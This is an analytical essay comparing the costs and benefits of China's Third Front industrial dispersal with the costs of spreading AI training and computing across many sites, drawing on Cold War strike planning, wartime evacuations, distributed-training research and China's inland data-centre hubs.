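In the 1960s the Third Front plants had the newest technology in China. After 1978 foreign companies and imported technology went mainly to the coast, and Marukawa argues that the inland plants fell behind as a result. Their workforces also became closed, as colleagues married one another and their children took jobs in the same firm, and this made the firms slow to change. Zhao describes the same pattern at the nuclear bases, where the slogan for workers was to devote first their youth, then their whole lives and then their descendants.

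Liu Honghai writes that offices on the coast made up for poor transport and brought inland firms news of the market, but that the firms lost large numbers of scientists and engineers through their links with the coast. Liu blames the planned economy more than geography. Managers were used to making whatever the state ordered and had little contact with customers.

Secrecy could isolate researchers even in the capital. After leaving the weapons programme, Zhou Guangzhao recommended six of its researchers for visits abroad, but only four could go. He Xiantu, a neutron-bomb specialist at the theory institute and one of the three writers of the tribute, was working in Beijing and waited eight years because officials hesitated to let him travel.

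## Whether the protection was worth its price

The Third Front cost China money, left machines idle and took time away from research, and the attack that its leaders feared never came. Whether the protection was worthwhile depends on how likely an attack looked at the time and how much more of China's industry would have survived one because it was dispersed.

### Dispersal as insurance

Dispersing factories is like insuring a house. The owner pays a premium every year and gets nothing back if there is no fire. Dispersal is worthwhile if the chance of an attack, multiplied by the loss that dispersal would prevent, is greater than the cost of dispersing.

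Suppose a country's factories produce 100 units a year when concentrated and 90 when dispersed. An attack would destroy 60 units of output if they were concentrated and 30 if they were dispersed. If p is the chance of an attack, expected output is 100 − 60p units from concentrated factories and 90 − 30p from dispersed ones. The two are equal when p is one third, so a government should disperse its factories only if it thinks the chance of an attack is higher than that.

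This assumes that the cost and the damage last equally long. A country pays the premium for as long as the danger lasts, but it may repair bomb damage within a few years. Suppose the invented country pays 10 units a year for 15 years, and an attack would cut its output for three years. Dispersal then costs 150 units and saves 90, so it would not be worthwhile even if an attack were certain. The answer changes if output is worth more in wartime, when a country without weapons may not survive. If a unit is worth five times as much in war, the saving is worth 450 units and the break-even chance is one in three again. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about dispersal because they value the ability to keep fighting differently.

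Marukawa's output figures give a rough idea of the real premium. Because of where it built, China lost about 14 per cent of the industrial output it could have had in 1975. In the invented country, a premium of 14 units raises the break-even chance of attack from one third to almost one half. Marukawa's full estimate, which includes the choice of heavy over light industry, is a loss of nearly 40 per cent. A premium that large would exceed the 30 units that dispersal saves, so dispersal would not be worthwhile even if an attack were certain. The smaller figure is fairer, since a government expecting war would have wanted heavy industry wherever it built. These thresholds are only illustrations, because nobody knows what share of China's industry an attack would have destroyed.

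Dispersal can also change the chance of an attack. An enemy who expects to destroy less has less reason to strike. Suppose the chance is 30 per cent while the factories are concentrated. If dispersal leaves it unchanged, the premium is slightly too high. If dispersal lowers it to 20 per cent, the expected loss, including the premium, falls from 18 units to 16, and dispersal is worthwhile. But a large building programme can look like preparation for war, or give an enemy a reason to strike before it is finished. If the chance starts at 40 per cent, dispersal is worthwhile if the chance stays the same, but not if the programme raises it to 50 per cent.

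### American plans against the nuclear sites

American officials discussed attacking China in 1963 and 1964, but their target was its nuclear programme. President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable, according to declassified records examined in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, recalled Kennedy wondering whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants. In June 1963 Foster told a White House meeting that Soviet cooperation would make it possible to deal with China, if necessary by "an accidental drop on their facilities". *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (Unredacted, 2014) explains that the government cut these words when it first published the record of the meeting.

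In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. On 31 July a senior Pentagon official asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan a non-nuclear air attack that would delay the programme as much as possible. The plan they finished in December needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Meanwhile the CIA and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, discussed landing commandos. Kennedy doubted that aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without being shot down.

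In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished a study of the options. He thought an attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild its plants underground and strengthen its air defences. The United States might not have found all the important sites, and an effective attack would have had to hit several of them almost at once. China might also have retaliated against Taiwan or American bases.

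On 15 September 1964, less than a month after Li and colleagues proposed the Third Front's site rules, President Johnson accepted his advisers' view that letting China test a nuclear weapon was better than attacking its nuclear sites unprovoked. The advisers kept open the option of attacking those sites if war broke out for other reasons. In November, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear plants would be worth targeting if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. When Johnson escalated the war in 1965, he deliberately avoided steps that could have led to fighting with China.

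Mao's fear of an American attack therefore had some basis, although Chinese leaders could not have known most of this. But the discussions concerned a handful of nuclear plants, most of them already deep in the interior. They give little reason to think the United States was likely to bomb ordinary factories in Shanghai or Tianjin unless the Vietnam War grew into a war with China.

The same records suggest that hiding and separating a few vital sites did reduce the danger. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, which they thought would come from a reactor at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant that Robert Johnson believed was unfinished. Lanzhou had produced enough by August 1964, so a raid on Baotou that summer would probably not have prevented the test in October. Uncertainty about the targets was one of Johnson's main arguments against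 an attack. However, China had begun building these plants in 1958, long before the Third Front, so they are better evidence for protecting a few essential sites than for moving whole industries.

### Soviet soundings in 1969

The danger from the Soviet Union looked more serious. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, and the two sides fought again over the following months. According to Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), Moscow asked the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy that summer how they would react to a nuclear attack on China. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet intelligence officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

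American officials disagreed about what the question meant. Secretary of State William Rogers told President Nixon in September that the chance of a Soviet strike was "substantially less than fifty-fifty". National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger wrote on another memorandum that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly", as documents in Burr's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (2001) show. The French foreign minister thought Moscow wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

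Gerson agrees with the French minister and finds no evidence that Moscow ever seriously considered a nuclear strike. Soviet planners may have considered a non-nuclear one more seriously. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister wanted to use nuclear weapons without restriction and that a senior general, Nikolai Ogarkov, argued against it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* cites American intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering a pre-emptive strike on China's nuclear sites. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), American commanders in the Pacific noted that Soviet forces near the border had doubled in three years, but could not tell whether this was a precaution or preparation for an attack. Gerson's reading fits the outcome best,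 since Moscow got the talks it wanted, but a threat meant to frighten China could still have ended in war.

Rogers estimated the chance of a strike on nuclear plants, so his figure cannot be used directly in the insurance calculation. Suppose that chance was two in five, and that one such strike in four would have grown into a general war. The chance of an attack on China's main industrial cities would then have been one in ten, far below the break-even chance of one in three. The two-in-five and one-in-four figures are guesses, but the main weakness in any attempt to justify the whole programme by the events of 1969 is that a limited strike might not have become a general war.

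Chinese leaders thought the danger was greater than one in ten. On 27 August 1969 the head of the CIA told reporters about the Soviet soundings, and China immediately set up a group to prepare to move people and critical industries out of the large cities. Fearing a surprise attack, Mao and other leaders left Beijing in mid-October, and on 18 October China put its few nuclear weapons on full alert. This fear prompted the second wave of Third Front construction, but new factories took years to build. The Chinese and Soviet prime ministers had already met in September, and border talks began that autumn. China therefore paid for most of the second wave after the most dangerous months had passed. The leaders could not be sure of that in late 1969, but they had more reason to doubt the danger in 1970 and 1971, when spending on the programme peaked.

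### A signal of readiness for a long war

According to Naughton, Chinese defenders of the Third Front usually argue that first the United States and then the Soviet Union were unpredictable threats, and that extreme measures were right because they showed China was determined to stay independent and to fight a long war if necessary. On this argument, the programme could have succeeded by making an attack less likely, even if no factory ever came under fire.

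There is good evidence that the prospect of a long war frightened Soviet leaders. In July 1969 four Chinese marshals advised their leaders to turn any quick Soviet attack into a drawn-out ground war. In September Premier Zhou Enlai told the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that China would fight to the end if the Soviet Union destroyed its nuclear bases. Gerson argues that China, with fewer than ten missiles, relied on the threat of a long conventional war to deter a nuclear attack. Soviet leaders feared an invasion by huge numbers of Chinese soldiers, and the CIA thought the risk of a protracted war made even a non-nuclear strike unattractive to Moscow.

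Gerson's argument rests on the size of China's army and population and on its experience of guerrilla war, and gives no role to the new factories. The factories could have made the threat of a long war more believable, because an army cannot fight for years without ammunition. But before 1970 Panzhihua produced no iron and the Chengdu–Kunming railway was not open. The programme was also secret, which would have weakened it as a signal, though foreign analysts could see some of the preparations. American photo-interpreters described military dispersal in the CIA's *Military Deployment Dispersal and Defensive Activity in China* (1970), and others later identified the weapons complex at Zitong. Soviet leaders might also have known enough to be impressed, but no Soviet document in these accounts mentions the Third Front as a reason for restraint.

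China also had cheaper ways of sending the same message. It dug air-raid shelters, stockpiled necessities and repeatedly announced that 700 million people would resist. These measures could be ready within months.

### Naughton's verdict and the replies to it

Naughton rejects the usual defence of the Third Front, writing that its facilities played a purely symbolic role in strategic competition and "never provided any concrete ...". He also doubts that it made sense to spend scarce money on small, half-finished machinery plants that might not have survived a nuclear attack.

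The lack of a war does not prove that the Third Front was a mistake, just as a house that never burns down does not prove that insuring it was foolish. The fair test is what China's leaders could reasonably have believed when they spent the money. Even a "purely symbolic" role would have been worth something if it had made an enemy more cautious.

The doubt about survival is harder to answer, because dispersal protects a country only if the dispersed factories can work in wartime. In the invented country, dispersal saves 30 units in an attack. If the dispersed factories have only an even chance of working, the expected saving falls to 15 units, and the chance of attack at which dispersal breaks even rises from one third to two thirds. Many Third Front plants lacked water, power or transport, and some steelworks could hardly make steel. Much of the programme would have given little protection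 in a war in 1969.

Distance and dispersal would have protected the sites much better against ordinary bombs than against an all-out nuclear attack. The American plan of December 1963 needed a large number of flights to damage just a few nuclear plants. But the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons in 1964, enough to hit every one of the Third Front's 45 production and research bases if it found them. Mountain valleys would have limited the damage from each explosion, but the bases' main protection would have been that the enemy had more important targets.

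Naughton's verdict is therefore too strong for all possible wars but probably right about the programme China built. Planners could have justified a smaller programme that completed and protected the few plants an enemy had discussed attacking. Starting hundreds of ordinary machinery plants at once was hard to justify, because unfinished factories gave no protection in the years of greatest danger.

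### Industries that moved during a war

In three earlier cases, the attack did come. After Japan invaded in 1937, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government moved factories from eastern China to Sichuan. The Soviet Union evacuated factories eastwards after the German invasion of June 1941, and Germany dispersed its aircraft industry in 1943 and 1944 to escape Allied bombing. Mao had the first two in mind in 1964.

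| | Output lost | Recovery | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist China | Most of the country's modern industry, which was in the east | Sichuan's heavy industry was still growing in 1943 | The government fought on until 1945, but many factories then went back to the coast |
| Soviet Union | Industrial output in November 1941 was about half its June level | Most evacuated plants were working by mid-1942 | More than a third of the arms-making capacity in the west moved east |
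| Germany (aircraft) | Heavy damage to buildings in February 1944 | Deliveries in March were higher than in January | Output rose from about 15,600 aircraft in 1942 to about 39,800 in 1944 |

The Soviet case is the strongest evidence for a rear base. About 80 per cent of the country's arms-making capacity was in the west, according to figures Naughton cites from the economic historian Mark Harrison. If more than a third of that moved, the east had at least 47 per cent of the national total after the evacuation, counting the fifth that was already there. The Soviet Union built more than 25,000 aircraft in 1942, compared with fewer than 16,000 in 1941. Output fell very sharply in late 1941, although some of the loss came from losing territory and would have happened however well the factories moved.

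The Soviet Union could also move its evacuated machines to an industrial base it had built in the Urals during the 1930s, which included the steelworks at Magnitogorsk. The region had produced iron for centuries, and in the 1950s Magnitogorsk was still the cheapest supplier of steel to the Moscow area, even including transport costs. Preparing this base in advance cost the Soviet economy little because the new plants also made sense in peacetime, unlike much of the Third Front.

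Sichuan was far less ready, with 2.9 per cent of China's industrial workers and less than 1 per cent of its industrial capital in 1936. Wartime investment raised producers' goods, such as metals and machinery, from under 10 per cent of the province's industrial output to 40 per cent in 1943. This kept some arms production going but could not replace what Japan had captured. After the war most of the migrant workers left and output fell substantially. The lasting gains were a few large enterprises, including the Chongqing steel mill, and geological surveys that found the ore at Panzhihua.

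The US Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's post-war study of the air campaign, found that dispersal was only one reason for Germany's recovery. German aircraft factories also had spare capacity, and the bombs damaged buildings more than machine tools, so managers could move the tools and restart production within weeks. Dispersed workshops needed constant deliveries of parts from one another, so they suffered badly when Allied bombing crippled the railways later in 1944. Shiyan, with its 23 sub-factories in separate valleys, would have had the same weakness.

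All three countries moved machinery after the fighting had started and saved a lot of it. The large advantage of waiting is that factories stay where they work best in peacetime, and the country pays nothing for remoteness or dispersal if war never comes. Moving existing machines is also quicker than building from scratch. Soviet plants were running again within months, whereas Li Fuchun expected the arms base around Chongqing to take three years, even though Chongqing was an industrial city.

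Waiting until war starts to move factories works only if there is time to move them. Soviet and Chinese factories could load their machines onto trains and boats because the German army had to advance over land and Japan took more than a year to reach Wuhan. Germany had no such distance to retreat into, but each air raid destroyed only part of its industry, which left time to move the rest. A surprise nuclear attack could have destroyed most of Shanghai's factories before they could be moved. Building in advance is therefore most valuable against a surprise nuclear attack, but that is also the attack a mountain base was least certain to survive.

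To prepare for a slower war, China could have built railways, power stations and workshops in the interior and listed the machines to move there, while leaving most of those machines running on the coast. This would have cost much less, and some of the railways and power stations would have been useful even without a war. Building second sites in advance was reasonable for the few plants that China could not have replaced, such as those that made nuclear material. The nuclear ministry was planning these sites before Mao demanded a rear base for the whole economy.

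## What it costs to spread AI computing over many sites

At Shiyan, lorries carried parts from valley to valley for final assembly. Data centres that share a job exchange data through optical fibre, which costs far less than hauling engines over mountain roads. The amount of data they must exchange depends on the kind of work, and an AI laboratory does several kinds at once.

### Which work needs chips close together

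The most demanding job is a training run, the single large computation that produces a model. A language model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In each step of a run, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change each parameter so that the model predicts the text better, and make the changes. The proposed changes together are called the gradient, which has one number for each parameter.

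*Agora* (2026), a paper about training models over the internet, explains why chips depend on one another during training. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide each copy among many chips, which exchange partial results throughout each training step. The copies then combine their gradients and all make the same change, because otherwise they would drift apart. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one before it starts the next step. Traffic within a copy is so heavy that engineers keep each copy at one site. But the copies combine their gradients only once per step, so they can be in different cities. Engineers call training with several copies in this way data parallelism.

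Other research splits more easily. A researcher testing an idea on a small model needs one group of chips in one place, and only code and data from other sites. Reinforcement learning also splits well. In it, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the next update makes the better ones more likely. Distant sites can produce attempts with a version of the model that is two to five updates old while they receive a newer one, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Producing the attempts took about four times as much computing as the updates did.

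AI agents that write code or run experiments are even easier to spread out. Each agent needs enough chips to run one copy of the model, and it sends mostly text to other sites. Computing work is shifting toward uses like these. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large cluster to go into reinforcement learning and generating training data rather than the classic training run (*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*). Demand for coding assistants was already so high in April 2026 that Chinese AI developers had to ration access, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026).

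Even when work splits easily, spreading it over small sites can leave chips idle, because each job has to fit within a site. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and wants to run experiments that each need 6,000. One site can run 16 at a time, with 4,000 chips left over. Ten sites of 10,000 chips can run only one each, with 40,000 left over in total. Small experiments and agents can use the leftover chips if there are enough of them, so dispersal wastes the least capacity for a laboratory with a lot of small work and the most for one that wants to run many medium-sized experiments at once.

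### The arithmetic of one exchange

The time two sites need to exchange gradients depends far more on the capacity of the link than on the distance between them. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each number in the gradient takes two bytes. One exchange is then 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, which a link carrying 10 terabits per second needs 1.6 seconds to send. A signal in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a distance of 5,000 kilometres adds about 25 milliseconds each way. Moving the second site from 50 kilometres away to 5,000 would lengthen the exchange by less than 2 per cent.

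How much a 1.6-second exchange slows training depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 updates to train. If those updates were spread over 60 days, each would take about 22 seconds. The exchange would take 1.1 seconds on the same link and slow the run by about 5 per cent. Larger clusters finish each update sooner, so an exchange of the same length slows them by a larger percentage.

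Epoch AI analysed an extreme case, a training run using 10 gigawatts of power, which is more than the capacity of the largest American power plant. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and be trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in 100 days. The run would use 23 sites beside gas-fired power stations in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Epoch AI estimated that each batch could contain about 1.1 billion tokens, so the run would update the model 1.8 million times, about once every 4.8 seconds. The links would have to carry 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second.

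| | Trillion-parameter model, 10-terabit link | Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, 6-petabit links |
|---|---|---|
| Data in one exchange | 2 terabytes | 144 terabytes |
| Time to send it | 1.6 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| Delay from distance | 0.025 seconds | 0.024 seconds |
| Longest slowdown if a step takes 5 seconds | about 33% | about 4% |

The slowdowns in the table are for chips that sit idle during the exchange. In practice the chips can do some of the next computation while the data travels, so the real slowdowns would be smaller. Epoch AI allowed for a delay of at most 5 days in a 100-day run. It estimated that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the total, against about $90 billion to build the data centres and $150 billion for the computers in them.

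The weakest assumption in this calculation is the size of the batch. Epoch AI extrapolated it from published experiments, and the largest batch in DeepSeek v3's training was only 63 million tokens. Beyond a certain size, adding more text to a batch hardly improves the update. If the useful limit were a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, the same run would need ten times as many steps of about half a second each. The exchange would then take almost half as long as the computing, unless the owner bought much more network capacity. The owner could afford several times as much, since the network is a small part of the total cost, but the delay from distance means each exchange would still take at least about 25 milliseconds.

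All this requires dedicated fibre. On an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection, the trillion-parameter exchange would take about 27 minutes. An owner who cannot lay fibre between protected sites, or who expects an enemy to cut it, needs a way to train with far fewer exchanges.

### Exchanging less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. It is the best-known form of low-communication training, in which separate sites train one model while exchanging data only rarely. The method works as follows:

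1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, for example 30.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, to find how far it has moved.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. An "outer" update moves the shared model by the average difference, and also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.
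6. Every site replaces its copy with the updated shared model and begins again.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The average change is a drop of 0.07, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.93. The carried-over movement usually pushes it somewhat further in the same direction, which works better than averaging alone.

With 30 steps between exchanges, the trillion-parameter model would need to send data for 1.6 seconds only once every 150 seconds, a delay of about 1 per cent. But the copies diverge while they train separately, and averaging them produces a slightly worse model than if every chip had updated the same model together.

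In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how splitting training among several copies of a model affects its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. They trained models of different sizes with one, two, four or eight copies, using the same amount of text each time, and compared the loss with that from ordinary training.

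| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

A positive number means a worse model. More copies make the result worse, but the gap shrinks as the model grows. Charles and colleagues used this pattern to predict that two copies would beat ordinary training above a few billion parameters. When they trained models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training while sending less than a hundredth of the data.

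Even a 1 per cent increase in loss matters, because it takes a lot of extra computing to lower the loss by 1 per cent. From the same results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about 6. By the same trend, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times the compute of one site, while ordinary training over Epoch AI's dedicated fibre would take at most 5 per cent longer. An owner who can lay and protect the fibre is therefore better off using it. The factor of 1.8 is probably too high for a large model, because the trend comes from models with at most a few billion parameters, and splitting the training raised the loss by less as the models got larger.

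Under DiLoCo, every site still has to wait for the others when they synchronize, so one broken site can stop them all. In April 2026, a Google team tried to fix this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) by letting each group of chips, called a learner, train at its own pace. At each step, a central program running on ordinary processors collects one twenty-fourth of the model's parameters from whichever learners are ready, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. The program leaves failed learners out of the average until they return.

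To test this, they trained a model of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and simulated the failures expected from 1.2 million chips if each broke down once a year, which is about one failure every 26 seconds. Ordinary training, even with software that works around broken chips, spent 58 per cent of its time on useful steps. Training with eight separate learners spent 88 per cent, and the two resulting models scored almost the same on text tests (69.8 against 69.7). The method also matched ordinary training at 9 billion parameters and used about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

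On these figures, splitting a run speeds it up by half because groups of chips can work independently. A single campus can do that too, so the gain is not a benefit of dispersal. The fair comparison is between eight learners on one campus and eight on separate campuses, and the training method's overhead should be about the same in both. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used thousands of chips, not a million.

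The same team tested adding chips at distant sites for part of a training run. With a quarter more chips, ordinary training took 7 per cent longer than without them, because copying the model to the new sites and combining gradients over long distances took more time than the extra chips saved. The decoupled method finished 10 per cent sooner. This would help an owner who can use the chips at protected sites only at night, when they are not needed for other work.

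Researchers know less about how well these methods work in the later stages of building a model. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) point out in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* that most studies compare how well models predict text, and few examine how they perform after the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants. Douillard and colleagues report that their method does no harm at that stage, but their results cover only models far smaller than the ones laboratories sell.

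The largest training runs over the public internet are also small. By the end of 2025 they had used about a thousandth as much compute as the biggest models, according to Epoch AI. The best documented run trained INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters. Its contributors alternated about 38 minutes of computing with 7 minutes of exchanging data, so the exchanges took about 16 per cent of the time. A model of 72 billion parameters was in training on the same principle. These projects pool borrowed machines on slow connections, which is harder than what a state or a large company with its own fibre would have to do.

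### Training across sites in practice

Large companies already train models over several sites, mostly in the ordinary way with fast links. Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites and several clusters within them. Each group of 4,096 chips held one copy of the model, and the groups combined their gradients at every step, as Lockwood explains in *Multicluster training*. The distances may have been short. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, it is unclear how many sites Google used or how far apart they were, and for the later Gemini 2.5 the company split the work between nearby buildings. OpenAI also coordinated many sites to train GPT-4.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the problems that such runs pose for regulators. Nvidia has tested the approach over a longer distance, training a model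 of 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Microsoft is building a network of large data centres in different regions that can train a model together, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, about 25 times the $410 million price of the network in Epoch AI's example. The deals probably serve cloud customers as well, but they suggest that Epoch AI's figure is a low estimate of what a company would spend.

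These companies split their runs because no single place could supply enough power or chips, not to protect the runs from attack. A run that needs every site at every step stops when any one of them fails. With 23 sites in a ring, an enemy could attack the weakest one, or an unguarded stretch of fibre, and halt the whole computation until engineers found a way around the damage. Dispersal would protect most of the chips but make the run easier to interrupt, much as German aircraft workshops kept their machine tools but lost their railways. Decoupled training avoids much of this problem, because losing a site loses only that site's share of the work, but with many sites it needs more compute to reach the same quality.

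### Staff, spares and construction

The network is cheap, but a dispersed owner also has to pay for more of the things that a single campus would share, such as spare parts. Suppose one campus expects 100 failures of some component before the next delivery. The actual number typically varies by about 10 by chance, so 120 spares are almost always enough. If the same equipment were split among 25 sites, each would expect only four failures, but with a typical variation of two it would need eight spares to be equally safe, for a total of 200. The sites could lend parts to one another, but some repairs, such as replacing a broken cooling pump, may be too urgent to wait for a lorry.

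Staffing follows the same pattern, because even a small site needs engineers on duty around the clock. If each of Epoch AI's 23 sites needed 100 more people than its share of a single campus's staff, at $200,000 each, the extra staff would cost $460 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the cost of the buildings and computers. Recruiting 2,300 experienced people willing to live near rural power stations would probably be harder than covering their wages.

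Epoch AI also assumes that every site costs $12 million per megawatt, whatever its size, so its estimate leaves out any savings on buildings, cooling and power equipment from building a single large campus. It lists other disadvantages that are hard to price. The owner has to deal with many permitting authorities, and the software for scheduling work and saving progress becomes more complicated. A dispersed cluster also cannot run some training methods that a concentrated one can, including future ones that need much more communication. For these reasons Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to spread out only when they run short of power.

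Dispersal may shorten construction, though, because an owner who can use several smaller connections in different regions may get power sooner. American power companies take more than 55 months to process a request to connect a load of over 200 megawatts, and many are reluctant to build lines for a multi-gigawatt customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid has 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for data centres that agree to cut their use for 22 hours a year. But Epoch AI's 23 sites would each draw at least 300 megawatts, so none is small enough to avoid the slow queue by size alone. Epoch AI also chose its sites because they had spare electricity. A planner who chose sites in hills or underground for safety could expect less spare electricity and a longer wait.

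### China's inland computing hubs

China has been building data centres in its interior since early 2022, under a programme called East Data, West Computing. The government chose eight hubs. Three are around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, and a fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing, the largest cities in the west. Only the other four, in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, are remote. The Chengdu–Chongqing hub and all the remote hubs except Inner Mongolia are in the old Third Front region.

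The purpose was economic. Western China has land, a cool climate and more wind and solar power than it can use, while most demand for computing is in the east. The government also hoped the hubs would draw investment and skilled people to poorer provinces. The programme therefore places computing in remote regions but concentrates it in a few hubs. By March 2026 the eight hubs held more than 80 per cent of China's AI computing capacity, according to *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026), a *People's Daily* article on the Hunan provincial government's site.

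Sources disagree on how far computing has moved west. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds the largest clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, ranks provinces using data from a government research institute. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all close to rich eastern cities, come first. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are fourth and fifth, and Ningxia is not in the top ten. The rankings may differ partly because Ma maps individual clusters while ChinaTalk counts whole provinces. In either case, much of the new capacity went to the outskirts of big cities, not to the mountains.

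Many of the remote centres have been underused. Some western centres use only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, against an official target of more than 60 per cent, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. The Third Front's military plants were also in the 20 to 30 per cent range in the 1980s. ChinaTalk describes one centre built more than 20 kilometres outside a western city for its cool weather and cheap land. Fewer than half of its racks were filled, and the installed servers ran at under 30 per cent, so the centre used less than 15 per cent of what the building could hold. Running it cost more than 30 million yuan a year.

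Several of the causes come from remoteness. Some places lacked the fibre to move large amounts of data, so operators had to pay for more transmission. Skilled workers were scarce, as the north, east and south of China had 87.5 per cent of the country's data-centre specialists in 2021. Customers were also far away, and many eastern firms did not want to send their work west because of the delay.

The delay is a weaker reason than it sounds. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that more than 70 new data links now connect all eight hubs within 20 milliseconds. A delay of that length matters for remote surgery, but a person waiting for a chatbot's reply would not notice it, and it does not affect a training run inside one site. Training large models could wait for a cheap slot in the west, but many western centres had the wrong equipment, mainly general-purpose servers without AI chips.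 Others had bought a mixture of chips that could not easily work together.

Politics explains much of the rest. Provinces competed for data centres with subsidies, tax cuts and cheap rent, whether or not the centres had customers. Shaanxi, which is not one of the eight hubs, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. By late 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation and almost 400 more planned or under construction. Xi Jinping later asked at a party meeting whether every province had to develop AI and computing power. The government has since barred new large data centres in cities where existing ones run at less than half capacity.

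This happened while Chinese companies were short of computing. Caixin reported the rationing in April 2026, and rents for Nvidia's H100, an older but still useful AI chip, had risen by 20 to 30 per cent since the previous October, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*. The idle centres evidently could not supply the good chips in well-connected clusters that customers wanted. Some of the low utilisation figures date from before the shortage, so the western centres with usable chips are probably busier now.

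The electricity savings were small compared with the total cost of AI computing. At the Qingyang hub in Gansu, power costs 0.398 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which is 0.2 to 0.3 yuan less than in the east, according to the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026). The newspaper puts electricity at 60 per cent of a data centre's spending, which may be true of running costs, but most of the money in AI computing goes on chips and buildings. ChinaTalk estimates that electricity is only about 5 per cent of the total cost of a 400-megawatt site over three years, so a saving of about 40 per cent on the power bill lowers the total by only about 2 per cent. If the remote site runs at 50 per cent of capacity instead of 60, each useful hour of computing costs a fifth more.

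The programme is still growing. The 2026–30 energy plan, published in June 2026, treats computing as a new source of demand that can absorb surplus wind and solar power in the west. Ma thinks this could lead to much more building there. The sites are still small by American standards. Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

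Protection is part of a separate policy, the Communist Party Central Committee's July 2024 resolution to "develop China's strategic hinterland and ensure backup plans for key industries". Some commentators call this a new Third Front. Liang, in *Is China looking to Mao Zedong's 'Third Front'*, reports that the policy may have a military side but that its main concern seems to be economic security, above all American technology controls and foreign efforts to stop relying on Chinese supply chains. The computing hubs predate the resolution by two years, and the reasons given for them were cheap power and regional development. They would also be hard to hide, because most of China's AI computing is in a few large clusters, and Epoch AI tracks such sites with satellite images and building permits.

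## How much the Third Front can say about the speed of AI research

China put its computing hubs in the west for cheap power, not for safety. But security experts in the United States have debated since early 2025 whether rival states will attack each other's AI projects, and some recommend hiding and dispersing data centres.

### The debate about attacks on AI projects

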